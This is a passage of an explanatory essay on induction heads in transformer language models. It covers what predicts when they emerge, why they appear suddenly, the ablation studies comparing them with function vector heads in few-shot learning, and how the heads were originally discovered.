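The Pythia models trained on batches of 1,024 sequences with 2,048 tokens each. The formula predicts that their induction heads emerge after about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens. Doubling the batch size would cut the number of updates by 23% but increase the number of tokens by 55%, because each update would use twice as much text.

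Model size had no detectable effect, which fits the similar timing Olsson and colleagues saw across their models. The correlation between the predicted and observed numbers of tokens was 0.986, but this makes the formula look more accurate than it is, because both numbers include the product of batch size and context size, which varies enormously between configurations. On the harder test of predicting the number of updates for models left out of the fit, the formula still did well, explaining between 77% and 93% of the variation.

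The formula is less accurate for the models in the original study. Olsson and colleagues used about a million tokens per update in sequences of 8,192. The formula predicts emergence at about 0.4 billion tokens for these settings, but they observed it at 1–3 billion. Part of the gap may arise because Aoyama and colleagues define emergence as the start of the climb. The original models also had longer contexts than those used to fit the formula, and their learning rate took longer to reach its full value. The effects of batch and context size may hold more widely, but the formula's constant probably depends on settings that the formula leaves out.

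Aoyama and colleagues also studied which properties of text lead to induction heads. Models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer never formed them, presumably because such short texts contain too few repeated pairs. With context size fixed, increasing the share of training texts with repeated pairs produced stronger induction heads but had little effect on when they began to form.

They then generated text from the statistics of English word pairs and controlled two quantities separately. Frequency is how often a token that appeared earlier, followed by some other token, appears again. Reliability is how often the same token then follows it. If *f* is the frequency and *r* the reliability, the boundary between success and failure lies near

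$$r = 0.156\, f^{-0.378}$$

For a model to learn induction, the same continuation has to follow about 37% of the time when repeats make up 10% of tokens, and about 89% of the time when they make up only 1%. Reliability mattered more than frequency, which is expected if models learn induction because it predicts well, since training would do little to strengthen a rule that often applies but is usually wrong.

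In fully artificial data where each token was independent of the one before, adding many repeated pairs was not enough to produce induction heads by the prefix-matching measure, though other measures showed partial induction-like behaviour.

Models that formed induction heads earlier did not always reach a lower final loss. With a context of 1,024 tokens and a fixed amount of training text, larger batches made the heads emerge after fewer updates, but the final loss improved only up to a batch size of 64 and then got worse.

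### Why several parts produce a sudden change

These results predict when induction heads form but not why they form so quickly. Most explanations start from the fact that an induction head's parts are of little use separately. A previous-token head does not help with induction until a later head uses its output, and matching does not help until the model can copy the token it finds.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, tested this explanation by training a two-layer attention-only transformer on a toy task that did not involve language. The model received two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then had to give the label for one of the characters. The researchers assigned the labels at random in every sequence, so the model could not memorise them and had to look back at the earlier images and labels.

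The model first learned to limit its guesses to the two labels in its context, which gave 50% accuracy and a loss of 0.69 nats. It stayed at that level for a long time. Then its induction heads formed, and accuracy rose quickly to 99.99%.

A simplified calculation shows how such a plateau can arise. Suppose that success depends on the product of three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, each of which should reach 1:

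$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2, \qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = bc\,(1 - abc)$$

The second expression is how strongly training pushes *a* upwards. If all three numbers start at 0.1, the push is about 0.01. If *b* and *c* are already 1, it is 0.9, or 90 times as strong. Each part therefore learns slowly while the others are weak, and progress accelerates as they improve together. Singh and colleagues replaced the single numbers with vectors and also found a plateau followed by a rapid fall in the loss.

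To look for such parts in the transformer, they used a method they called clamping. From the start of training, they fixed some of the model's activations at the values that a finished component would produce, and let the remaining parts learn normally. Earlier studies had mostly intervened on models after training or on saved copies, which cannot show how one part affects the learning of another. For simplicity, these experiments used a model with only one active head in its second layer:

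| Fixed from the start | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a fall lasting about 200,000 updates |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Similar to the full model |
| Whole first layer | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a fall lasting about 75,000 updates |
| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a fall lasting about 50,000 updates |
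| First layer and copying | Matching | Closer to a smooth curve |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth curve with no plateau |

The plateau shortened or disappeared as fewer parts had to learn together. Singh and colleagues concluded that three parts interact to produce the sudden change: the first layer's copying of the previous item, the second layer's matching, and the copying of the label to the output. Earlier accounts had focused on matching and assumed that copying was easy.

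The division also explained why some data delayed the change. More kinds of character slowed the learning of matching but not of copying, and more possible labels did the reverse. Singh and colleagues suggested that a language model with a larger vocabulary might therefore form induction heads later, but they did not test this.

The model learned faster with several second-layer heads, though it needed only one to reach the same final accuracy. Each of the eight could learn the task when it was the only one active, but the phase change came later than in the full model.

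### The order in which the parts form

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* analyzes the same kind of process mathematically. The transformer receives *N* pairs of items and labels and must then predict the label of one item. It has two attention layers with one head each, and it stores each layer's output separately so that information from different layers cannot mix.

If every item and label is a vector of length *D*, the model has 28*D*² weights, or nearly 115,000 for *D* = 64. The paper proves that training can move them in only 19 independent directions, whatever the size of *D*. The items are random vectors with no preferred direction, so rotating all of them leaves the task unchanged. Because of this symmetry, training treats all coordinates alike, and each block of weights must follow a simple pattern with one or two adjustable numbers. The proof assumes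 that all weights start at zero and that every update uses the full data distribution.

In experiments, only three of the 19 numbers grew large, and together they form an induction head:

- *α* controls how strongly each label attends to the item before it.
- *β* controls how strongly the final item attends to the label whose stored item matches it.
- *γ* controls how strongly the model outputs the label it attends to.

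When the researchers let only these three numbers change, the loss followed almost the same course and fell slightly sooner, so the other 16 directions were unnecessary. The three numbers correspond closely to the three parts that Singh and colleagues found by clamping.

With some further simplifications, the paper proves that *γ* always develops first, then *β*, then *α*. An untrained attention head averages everything it can attend to, and this average contains a little of the correct label. Outputting the average lowers the loss slightly, so *γ* develops in a time proportional to *N*. Each label's average also contains a little of the item before it, which gives *β* a faint training signal. This signal weakens as the number of pairs grows, so *β* takes a time proportional to *N*². Once matching and output both work, *α* gets a strong training signal, and attention to the previous item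 develops quickly. The total time is proportional to *N*², so doubling the number of pairs roughly quadruples it.

This appears to conflict with results from language models, where Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads form after fewer updates when contexts are longer. In the toy task, extra pairs only make the right label harder to find, but a longer stretch of real text also contains more repeated pairs and gives each update more tokens to learn from. Aoyama and colleagues gave this explanation for a similar conflict with another artificial recall task. The quadratic law therefore describes how difficult the search is and shouldn't be used to predict when induction heads form in a language model.

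### A sudden change in a single layer

Interactions between parts may not be the only reason for the jump. The clamping experiments in the table isolated matching and copying, but not the first layer's step of attending to the previous token and copying it. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied this step alone in *Phase Transitions in Attention*. They trained a one-layer model on sequences of random tokens to output, at each position, the token before it.

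The theory is Bayesian. It starts with a probability for every possible attention pattern in an untrained model, then calculates which pattern becomes most probable after a given amount of training data. The task's symmetry reduces the question to a comparison of two patterns, one that attends equally to every position and one that attends only to the previous token.

With ordinary softmax attention, each pattern is a separate peak in probability. More data raises the previous-token peak. At about 300 training sequences in the main example, it becomes the higher of the two, and the most probable pattern switches abruptly. Physicists call this a first-order phase transition, as when water freezes. The theory closely matched the behaviour of trained networks, including the sharp drop in loss.

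The softmax causes the jump. When Lavie and colleagues repeated the analysis with linear attention, which omits the softmax, the model first learned to attend equally to every position and then shifted gradually towards the previous token as the amount of data increased.

The result is narrower than the phase change observed in language models. Lavie and colleagues compared separate networks trained on different amounts of data, whereas Olsson and colleagues followed individual models through training. The theory also assumes a very wide model and covers only the previous-token step, with the correct answer supplied at every position. A language model instead has to learn that step because it helps with another task. Still, the theory shows that part of an induction head can appear suddenly even when no other part has to be learned alongside it.

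The two kinds of explanation differ on how much warning the phase change would give. Lavie and colleagues concluded that a first-order transition gives no advance signal, so nobody could predict the new ability from measurements such as the loss. In the three-number model, however, *γ* and *β* grow before *α* completes the induction head, so a researcher who tracked them would be able to predict it. To do that in a language model, the researcher would need to know, before the ability appeared, which internal quantities to measure.

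## Whether induction heads explain in-context learning

Induction heads form at the same time as models get better at using context, but the timing does not show how much of the improvement they cause. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be "the mechanism for the actual majority of all in-context learning" in large transformers, but called their evidence preliminary and indirect. They defined in-context learning as the fall in loss over the course of a text, while much of the later dispute comes from studies that measured few-shot accuracy.

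### The thesis and its premises

The thesis combines three claims:

- Large models contain circuits that work in the same way as the induction heads of two-layer models, or in a similar way.
- These circuits complete fuzzy patterns as well as literal ones.
- Together they produce more than half of the improvement that comes from context.

Extending the thesis to few-shot learning also requires assuming that a falling loss is a good guide to few-shot ability. Olsson and colleagues said only that the two correlate on average.

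They offered six arguments and graded the strength of each. These are their grades for the claim that induction heads produce most in-context learning, with a dash where they gave none:

| Argument | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Smeared keys shift both | Medium | Medium | Weak |
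| Removing induction heads lowers the score | Strong | Medium | – |
| Induction heads can also match abstract patterns | – | – | Plausibility |
| The known mechanism should help with later tokens | Weak | – | – |
| Small and large models look alike | – | – | Analogy |
| Overall | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The evidence for the weaker claim, that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning, was graded strong overall for both kinds of small model and medium for large ones.

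The evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, graded medium, is based on timing. More than 75% of the final in-context learning score appears during the phase change, when induction heads form. Olsson and colleagues warned against crediting induction heads with that share, because other mechanisms could form at the same time. They added that later mechanisms could replace induction heads while the score stays level, so they considered their case stronger for the end of the phase change than for the end of training.

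"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also lists earlier results that fit its thesis poorly. O'Connor and Andreas had found that deleting every word except the nouns could improve a model's loss, even though this breaks up many of the word pairs that induction relies on. But the improvement was small and appeared only when they retrained the model on the altered text.

### Removing heads from small models

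The best causal evidence in the 2022 paper comes from ablation. Olsson and colleagues removed one head at a time from small models and measured the change in each model's in-context learning score. They repeated the test throughout training, performing more than 50,000 ablations in total. Six models with one to six layers and 12 heads per layer have 252 heads altogether, so testing each head in 200 saved copies of its model takes 50,400 ablations.

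Olsson and colleagues' main results use a method they called pattern-preserving ablation. It removes what a head contributes to the outputs of later heads but keeps its effect on where they attend. In the text "Mr Dursley was Durs", for example, a previous-token head lets an induction head find "ley". If the researchers removed the previous-token head completely, the induction head would lose its match. With the attention patterns preserved, it still attends to "ley" and copies it. The method therefore credits the induction head with the prediction but doesn't count the previous-token head's role in making the match possible.

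In the small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Removing most other heads raised the in-context learning score. This is possible because the score is a difference between two losses. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, for a score of 0.4. If removing a head raises these losses to 3.3 and 2.8, the score rises to 0.5 although the model has become worse at both positions. Olsson and colleagues suggested that some tokens can be predicted from either general knowledge or the context, so when a damaged model can no longer predict them from general knowledge, the context improves its predictions more.

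Ablation is a principled test in attention-only models, where all in-context learning must come from the heads and their contributions to the logits are nearly additive. Ablation is harder to interpret in models with MLPs, because the heads' effects no longer simply add. Removing a head could disrupt an MLP by changing its usual input, even if the head carried nothing useful. Conversely, an MLP might be able to get the same information from either of two heads, so removing just one would do little harm and both would look unimportant.

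Olsson and colleagues also reported two results they could not explain. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head changed the score in the opposite direction from removing the others. In the six-layer attention-only model, a head that was not an induction head developed late in training, and removing it had an effect much like reversing the phase change.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" did not include ablations of heads in its full-scale models because they would have required too much computation. Larger models have more heads, and each test takes more computation, so the researchers estimated that the total grows with the number of parameters to the power of 1.33. By that estimate, a complete set of tests takes about 10,000 times as much computation for a model with 13 billion parameters as for one with 13 million. The strongest evidence for the paper's thesis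 therefore covered only small models, although the thesis was mainly about large ones.

### The arguments from mechanism and from small models

Two other arguments were meant to help close this gap. The first builds on the comparison between induction heads and a nearest-neighbour algorithm, which improves as it gets more cases to search. Induction heads should therefore make later tokens easier to predict. This is a good reason to expect them to contribute something to in-context learning in models of any size, but it does not establish how much.

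Olsson and colleagues also argued by elimination that induction heads explain in-context learning in two-layer attention-only models. The only other candidate they could see was the plain copying head, but one-layer models have those too, and their in-context learning score stays low. The argument does not apply to large models, which have MLPs and many more kinds of head.

The second argument extrapolates from small models to large ones. Every ordinary model with more than one layer went through the phase change, reached a similar score and formed induction heads. Olsson and colleagues asked why, if a different mechanism takes over as models grow, none of their measurements revealed it. They also urged caution, because large models often behave very differently from small ones.

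### Why the score barely changes with model size

A change might stay hidden partly because the in-context learning score is nearly the same for a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model. But few-shot accuracy can rise steeply with model size, as GPT-3's did on arithmetic.

The choice of token positions does not explain this. When Olsson and colleagues measured the improvement up to the last token of the context (the 8,192nd), small models even improved slightly more than large ones from some starting points.

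Large models gain their advantage over small ones at the very start of a text, perhaps because they have stored more knowledge about the world and need less of the text to identify what it is. After that, the loss falls by about the same amount in every model. Olsson and colleagues thought this fall was probably harder for a large model to achieve, because it starts from a lower loss. A fall of 0.4 nats would then represent more learning in a large model than in a small one. But they could not explain why greater ability and greater difficulty should cancel so exactly.

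They also considered the possibility that the context supplies information a model cannot get any other way, and that this information therefore does not become harder to use as models improve. For example, however much a model knows, it has to read the name of a minor character in a new novel before it can predict that name, and even a two-layer model can repeat a name it has read.

Whatever the explanation, the constant score weakens the extrapolation. Two models with very different abilities can get the same score, so they could get it by different mechanisms.

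Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) found in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* that the way a model gets its depth can affect the score. They trained three models on the same 100 billion tokens. One was an ordinary 36-layer model with 3 billion parameters. A "grown" model began with four layers and reached 36 by repeatedly duplicating some of them during training. A "looped" model had 28 layers and applied eight of them twice. The grown and looped models both improved more than the ordinary one between early and late tokens. However, the looped model had a higher loss than the ordinary one at both the start and the end of the text, and it scored better because the gap was larger at the start. A higher score therefore does not necessarily mean better predictions.

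### Function vector heads

The main rival explanation for few-shot learning involves function vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples in the prompt demonstrate. Todd et al. and Hendel et al. both found that a model condenses the task into a compact vector. Adding this vector to the model's computation can make it perform the task without examples, such as giving a word's opposite when the prompt contains no pairs of opposites.

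Todd and colleagues' method for finding these heads starts by recording a head's average output over many intact prompts for one task. The researchers then shuffle the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task, and replace the head's output with the recorded average. The function vector score of head *a* is the resulting change in the model's output for the correct answer *y*:

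$$S_{FV}(a) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a}^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

Here *p̃* is the shuffled prompt and *ā^t* is the head's average output for task *t*. Suppose a shuffled antonym prompt pairs "hot" with "slow" and "big" with "cold", then ends with the query "up". If the model gives "down" a probability of 10%, and inserting the head's average output raises this to 25%, the head's score on that prompt would be 0.15.

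Yin and Steinhardt compared function vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven from the Pythia family, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama-2-7B. They used 26 tasks to identify function vector heads and another 19 to test the effect of removing heads. Each test prompt contained ten examples.

Induction heads and function vector heads were mostly distinct. In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function vector score did not overlap, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But the scores were correlated, and a typical top function vector head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of the heads in its model. The reverse was also true. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores can therefore remove heads that also carry information about the task.

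### Separating the two kinds of head

Yin and Steinhardt ran the ablations twice to deal with this overlap. They replaced the outputs of 1% to 20% of a model's heads with their averages and compared the results with those from removing heads at random.

The first round of experiments removed the heads with the highest scores. Removing function vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy the most, but removing induction heads also lowered it more than removing random heads did. As more heads were removed, the two effects converged, partly because the two sets overlapped more.

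In the second round, they removed induction heads while keeping the top 2% of function vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now lowered few-shot accuracy only about as much as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads still lowered it greatly, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head had similar effects.

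Yin and Steinhardt also measured the in-context learning score, which they call the token-loss difference. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this score more than removing function vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Function vector heads had looked more important on the other measure, and Yin and Steinhardt considered the choice of measure the main reason why their conclusions differed from the earlier ones.

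In models with fewer than 160 million parameters, removing either kind of head affected the token-loss difference no more than removing random heads did. This is hard to reconcile with the 2022 ablations, which found a clear effect in small models with MLPs. The two studies used different models, and Olsson and colleagues removed heads one at a time and preserved the attention patterns, while Yin and Steinhardt removed groups of heads and let the patterns change.

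The comparison also favours function vector heads because their score measures how much a head improves answers on few-shot tasks, whereas the induction score measures how much a head attends to the right place in random text. It isn't surprising that the function vector score is better at finding heads that matter for few-shot tasks. Yin and Steinhardt used different tasks to select heads and to test them, which rules out heads that help only with the selection tasks, but both sets contain the same kind of task.

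The separation is also imperfect. Protecting the top 2% of heads by one score leaves many other high-scoring heads unprotected, and in the smallest Pythia model, which has only 48 heads, 2% is a single head. The second round does show that large models can lose many strong induction heads and still learn from examples if they keep their best function vector heads. It cannot show whether a head that scores high on both measures helps by induction or by encoding the task.

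Kapl and colleagues repeated the second round on their three models and found the same split between the two measures. They also removed 9% of the heads and measured how much the loss rose at each position of a 4,096-token text. The increase from removing function vector heads appeared early and then mostly levelled off, while the increase from removing induction heads kept growing along the text. In the ordinary model, however, function vector heads still mattered more than induction heads, even for later tokens.

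This helps explain why the score favours induction heads. Suppose removing one group of heads raises the loss by 0.3 nats at both the 50th and the 500th token. The score does not change. If removing another group raises the loss by 0.05 nats at the 50th token and 0.2 at the 500th, the score falls by 0.15, even though the loss rises less at both tokens. A head can therefore have the largest effect on the in-context learning score without being the most important head for predicting late tokens.

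*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) selected function vector heads in three Pythia models by how strongly they responded to the labels in the examples, and found that some consistently pushed the model away from the correct answer. Removing a whole group of these heads would remove both those that help and those that hurt, so the net change in accuracy could understate the effects of individual heads.

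### Whether induction heads come first for a reason

Induction heads might still matter for few-shot learning if they help function vector heads develop. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight training checkpoints of each of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads around step 16,000. Induction scores rose sharply and then levelled off or declined slightly, while function vector scores rose gradually until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy began to improve around when induction heads appeared, well before function vector heads did, and kept improving afterwards.

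Many heads that ended up with high function vector scores began with high induction scores, which fell as their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction. They considered two explanations. One is that induction is an early version of the function vector mechanism, and the model gradually replaces it with something better. This does not account for function vector heads that never had a high induction score. The other is that these heads combine induction with another mechanism, and their induction scores fall only because they begin to attend to other things as well. In that case, function vector heads without much induction should matter less, yet removing them still considerably hurt performance.

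Yin and Steinhardt proposed testing the first explanation by removing induction heads during training. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) did something similar. They trained a billion-parameter model in the usual way and another with a method called Hapax, which removes most of the training signal for induction. When a pair of adjacent tokens had already appeared in the text, Hapax left the repeated pair's second token out of the loss, so the model still read that token but was not trained to predict it. This excluded 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss.

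The Hapax model developed fewer and weaker induction heads, and its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Having fewer training targets does not by itself explain the lower accuracy. After 5,000 steps, a model that had skipped the same number of randomly chosen tokens repeated sequences correctly 93.5% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the Hapax model.

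Şahin and colleagues then gave the ordinary and Hapax models 34 few-shot tasks that call for an answer the model has to produce for itself, such as the capital of Egypt after examples for Greece and China. In some of these tasks only a few answers are possible, so the right one may appear among the examples by chance. They therefore also tested prompts from which they had excluded the right answer:

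| | Ordinary model | Hapax model |
|---|---|---|
| Usual prompts | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Right answer excluded from the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Part of the ordinary model's accuracy came from copying answers in the examples. On three whole-sentence tasks, its accuracy fell from 39.2% to 4.7% when the researchers kept the right answer out of the examples. Under this condition, the ordinary and Hapax models acquired these abilities at about the same point in training. Function vector heads also developed in the Hapax model and remained important for its accuracy.

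This is evidence against the idea that a model needs a sudden burst of strong induction heads before it can learn from examples. Induction heads may still play a smaller role, because the Hapax model could sometimes repeat random sequences. Both models got most of the answers wrong, so the result might differ for more capable ones, although Şahin and colleagues saw similar trends with 2.8 billion parameters. A stricter version of Hapax also left out repeats of similar tokens, bringing the total left out to 52.5% of the training tokens. It did worse than the ordinary model on most tasks with the usual prompts, but when the right answer was excluded, it did better on most of the tasks where the two differed significantly.

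The experiment also clarifies what the in-context learning score measures. The score jumped in the ordinary model but got worse in the Hapax model, even though the two models had similar few-shot accuracy. When Şahin and colleagues calculated the score only from tokens that copying could not predict, the ordinary model's jump disappeared. If the usual score mainly reflects copying, that could also explain why it barely changes with model size, since a two-layer model can already copy repeated text.

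### Studies that found large effects on few-shot accuracy

Some ablation studies seem to contradict Yin and Steinhardt. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, removed the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. In one task, the model had to label a sequence of letters "Foo" if it repeated a pair, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if it did not. Guessing would be right half the time. With ten examples, the results for Llama-3-8B were:

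| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 91.3% |
| 1% at random | 85.9% |
| Top 1% by induction score | 59.7% |
| 3% at random | 79.7% |
| Top 3% by induction score | 51.5% |

Removing about ten heads lowered accuracy by 31.6 percentage points, the largest fall among the tests that removed 1% of heads. The same test lowered InternLM2-20B's accuracy by 14.7 points. Crosbie and Shutova took the random heads used for comparison from the same layers as the induction heads, so the difference between the two is not simply due to some layers being more important.

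They also measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none on ordinary language tasks. When Llama-3-8B had to decide whether a sentence was subjective, removing the top 1% of induction heads cut the benefit of the examples by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. In a sentiment task, removing induction heads left the model slightly worse with examples than without them. The exception was a hate speech task, where removing induction heads from Llama-3-8B was not clearly worse than removing random ones.

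A further test left the heads in place but blocked the attention that induction would need. In the letter task, blocking it in the top 1% of heads lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy to 65.3%, nearly as much as removing the heads did. Crosbie and Shutova concluded that the heads mainly rely on this attention pattern. But the label in each example follows a colon, so the block also stopped the final colon from attending to any earlier label. It would therefore also have cut off the labels from a head that used them in some other way.

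These results are consistent with Yin and Steinhardt's first round, in which removing induction heads also did more harm than removing random heads. Crosbie and Shutova did not control for overlap with function vector heads, so some of the induction heads they removed may also have been function vector heads. They also noted that their method cannot show whether induction heads are the only mechanism that matters.

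The kind of task probably matters as well. In Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, the answer is always one of a few labels that appear in the examples, so a head that finds and copies a label can help directly. Yin and Steinhardt drew most of their tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection, which includes many tasks whose answers do not appear in the examples.

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to strengthen induction by mixing short copying exercises into ordinary training text. Their models had 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. In one version of the exercises, 20 random tokens were followed by the same 20. Other versions reversed the second copy or mixed the two directions. The exercises became less frequent as training went on, and every model of a given size trained for the same number of steps.

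Sabry and Belz concluded that the exercises reliably increased induction activity but did not consistently improve few-shot results. Their detailed measurements varied with model size. In the two smaller sizes, the exercises made induction heads appear in earlier layers and in slightly greater numbers. In the largest size, the model trained only on ordinary text had higher early peaks in induction scores, and 12 of its heads showed some induction, compared with 6 in the model that had practised forward copying. The ordinary model was also clearly better on few-shot tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection. The smaller models therefore support the conclusion that more induction does not improve few-shot learning, but in the largest size the model with stronger induction also had better results.

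The exercises also replaced ordinary text. At every size, models given the exercises were worse at predicting new text, which could have offset some benefit from better copying.

Removing induction heads still lowered few-shot accuracy in all of these models. The changes for the models trained on ordinary text and on forward copying were:

| Model size | Ordinary text: induction heads removed | Ordinary text: random heads removed | Copying exercises: induction heads removed | Copying exercises: random heads removed |
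|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Sabry and Belz suggested that the exercises produced spare induction heads that could stand in for one another, while ordinary training made the model depend on a few. The 17% improvement from removing random heads in the smallest model suggests that the figures are noisy. The test also removed at least one head from every layer, or about 4–8% of all heads, so some of the removed heads must have done little induction. Like Crosbie and Shutova, Sabry and Belz did not control for function vector heads.

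| Study | Protected function vector heads? | Effect of removing induction heads on few-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Crosbie and Shutova | No | Usually much larger than for random heads |
| Sabry and Belz | No | Larger than for random heads |
| Yin and Steinhardt, first round | No | Larger than for random heads |
| Yin and Steinhardt, second round | Yes, the top 2% | Similar to random heads above a billion parameters |
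| Kapl and colleagues | Yes, the top 2% | Smaller than for function vector heads |

The large effects come from tests that did not protect function vector heads from removal. Even when these heads are protected, the effect can depend on the model. When Kapl and colleagues removed larger numbers of induction heads, their grown and looped models lost more few-shot accuracy than the ordinary one.

### The versions of the thesis that survive

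The original claim is still well supported for small attention-only models if in-context learning means the decrease in loss from earlier to later tokens in a text. In these models, induction heads produce most of that decrease, and researchers understand the basic mechanism.

The narrower claim that still holds in larger models is that induction heads contribute more than function vector heads to the difference between early and late predictions. This does not mean they produce most of the difference, and Yin and Steinhardt found that the gap between the two contributions shrinks as models grow.

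The evidence does not support induction heads as the main source of few-shot learning in large models. They probably help when the answer is already in the examples, which could account for part of the effect Crosbie and Shutova found. Induction could still help function vector heads develop, since some heads change from one role to the other. But the Hapax experiment makes it unlikely that strong literal copying must come first.

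It is harder to rule out a broader version of the thesis, in which the heads match and copy something more abstract than tokens. Olsson and colleagues included fuzzy matching from the start, but the later ablations selected heads by how well they match identical tokens in random text. Removing those heads cannot refute the broader claim. Feucht and colleagues, for example, argued that heads that copy whole words or concepts may matter more widely for in-context learning than heads that copy tokens.

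*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) extended the idea from words to operations by studying addition problems whose answers are all one too high. At the equals sign, a group of heads supplied the add-one function, with each head contributing a different part. The proposed circuit resembles an induction circuit, except that it carries a function instead of a token. Similar circuits appeared in Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The study also linked these heads to function vector heads, so the two explanations of few-shot learning may partly describe the same mechanism.

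To test this broader version, researchers would need a way to identify abstract induction heads before measuring their effect on few-shot accuracy. Otherwise they could count any head that helps a model learn from examples as an induction head, and the thesis would be true by definition.

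## Why a general copying mechanism came first

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads while looking for "simple algorithmic patterns, motifs, or frameworks" in small transformers that might also apply to larger ones. They had chosen a type of model and a way of analysing it, but no particular behaviour to explain, such as copying or in-context learning.

### How researchers found induction heads

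According to the statement of contributions in the 2021 paper, Nelson Elhage built the attention-only models, Chris Olah and Neel Nanda analysed them, and Olah discovered induction heads.

In the published analysis, the researchers narrowed the problem by scoring every possible Q-, K- and V-composition between the two layers, which gives 432 scores with 12 heads in each layer. A few second-layer heads stood out because their keys drew on the same first-layer head. The researchers then only had to work out what these heads did with the information. Their attention patterns suggested that they searched for the token that would come next.

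Because of the software error that Olah later corrected, the score used in this search highlighted induction and hid other composition. The researchers had unintentionally built something close to an induction detector. The discovery did not depend on the error, since the link to the previous-token head still appeared after the correction, but the error made induction look like the only thing in the model that needed explaining.

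Nanda gave a more visual explanation in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, though he stressed that this was a guess because he had joined Anthropic after the discovery. Suppose a 30-token passage appears again 100 tokens later. Throughout the second copy, an induction head attends 99 tokens back, which produces a diagonal stripe in a heat map of its attention. Anyone looking through the attention patterns of many heads would probably notice it.

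The link to in-context learning began with a different observation, a bump in the training loss of a two-layer model. Olah saw the bump, had the idea of checking which parts of the per-token loss changed most during it, and then made the connection. According to Olsson and colleagues, Catherine Olsson did most of the research that followed, with Olah as mentor, including many rounds of experiments that did not appear in the paper.

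The researchers had therefore planned the choice of models and the mathematical approach, but came across the heads and the bump along the way. They also planned the next step, since the 2021 paper already announced a second paper on induction heads in larger models. The statements of contributions give no dates, so they don't show whether Olah noticed the heads or the bump first.

### Attention was easier to analyse than MLP layers

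Removing the MLP layers strongly influenced what the researchers could find. An attention-only model can do little except predict from the current token and move information between positions, so its most interesting mechanism was likely to involve using information from earlier in the text.

Elhage and colleagues gave two reasons for starting with attention. The image networks in the Distill work had no attention heads, so researchers needed new methods to study them in transformers. The team had also made much less progress with MLPs, which Nanda described on AXRP as "really hard."

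The algebra was not the main difficulty. In a one-layer model, the input to the MLP neurons at position *i* is

$$a_i = W_I W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} \alpha^h_{ij}\, W_I W_{OV}^h W_E\, t_j$$

where *W_I* is the matrix through which the MLP reads the residual stream. This is the formula for the logits with *W_I* in place of the unembedding matrix. It tells a researcher how strongly each token excites each neuron, either directly or through a head that attends to it. Another matrix product gives the effect of each active neuron on the logits.

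These numbers are useful only if a researcher can say what the neuron represents. Elhage and colleagues had reasons to expect this to be possible. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, which gives it more room to keep features separate. The non-linear step also acts on each neuron individually, which should encourage the model to give each feature its own neuron. In practice, they found it hard to form any hypothesis about most neurons. The exceptions were neurons about 5% of the way through the model, which often responded to groups of short phrases with similar meanings.

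### Copying has a simple mathematical signature

Most of what a head can do is hard to recognise automatically. To see why "Israel" followed by "K" should lead to "nes", a researcher has to know what the Knesset is. Recognising copying requires no knowledge of the language, because the input and output are the same token. Researchers can therefore use the eigenvalue scores to detect both copying and matching without reading the tables. Elhage and colleagues wrote that copying was the behaviour they were most excited to detect automatically.

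But a detector for copying can make other regular behaviour look like noise. Consider a head that swaps two opposites, so that attending to "hot" raises the logit of "cold" and the other way round:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 1 and −1, so its copying score is 0, about the same as a random matrix's, even though the head follows a rule as simple as copying. A researcher who sorted heads by this score would find the copying heads first, even if heads like this one were just as common.

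The early discovery of induction heads is poor evidence of how common copying is compared with other mechanisms. However, the heads also passed the test on random tokens, which suggests that they are not an artefact of the method.

### The rule works for any tokens

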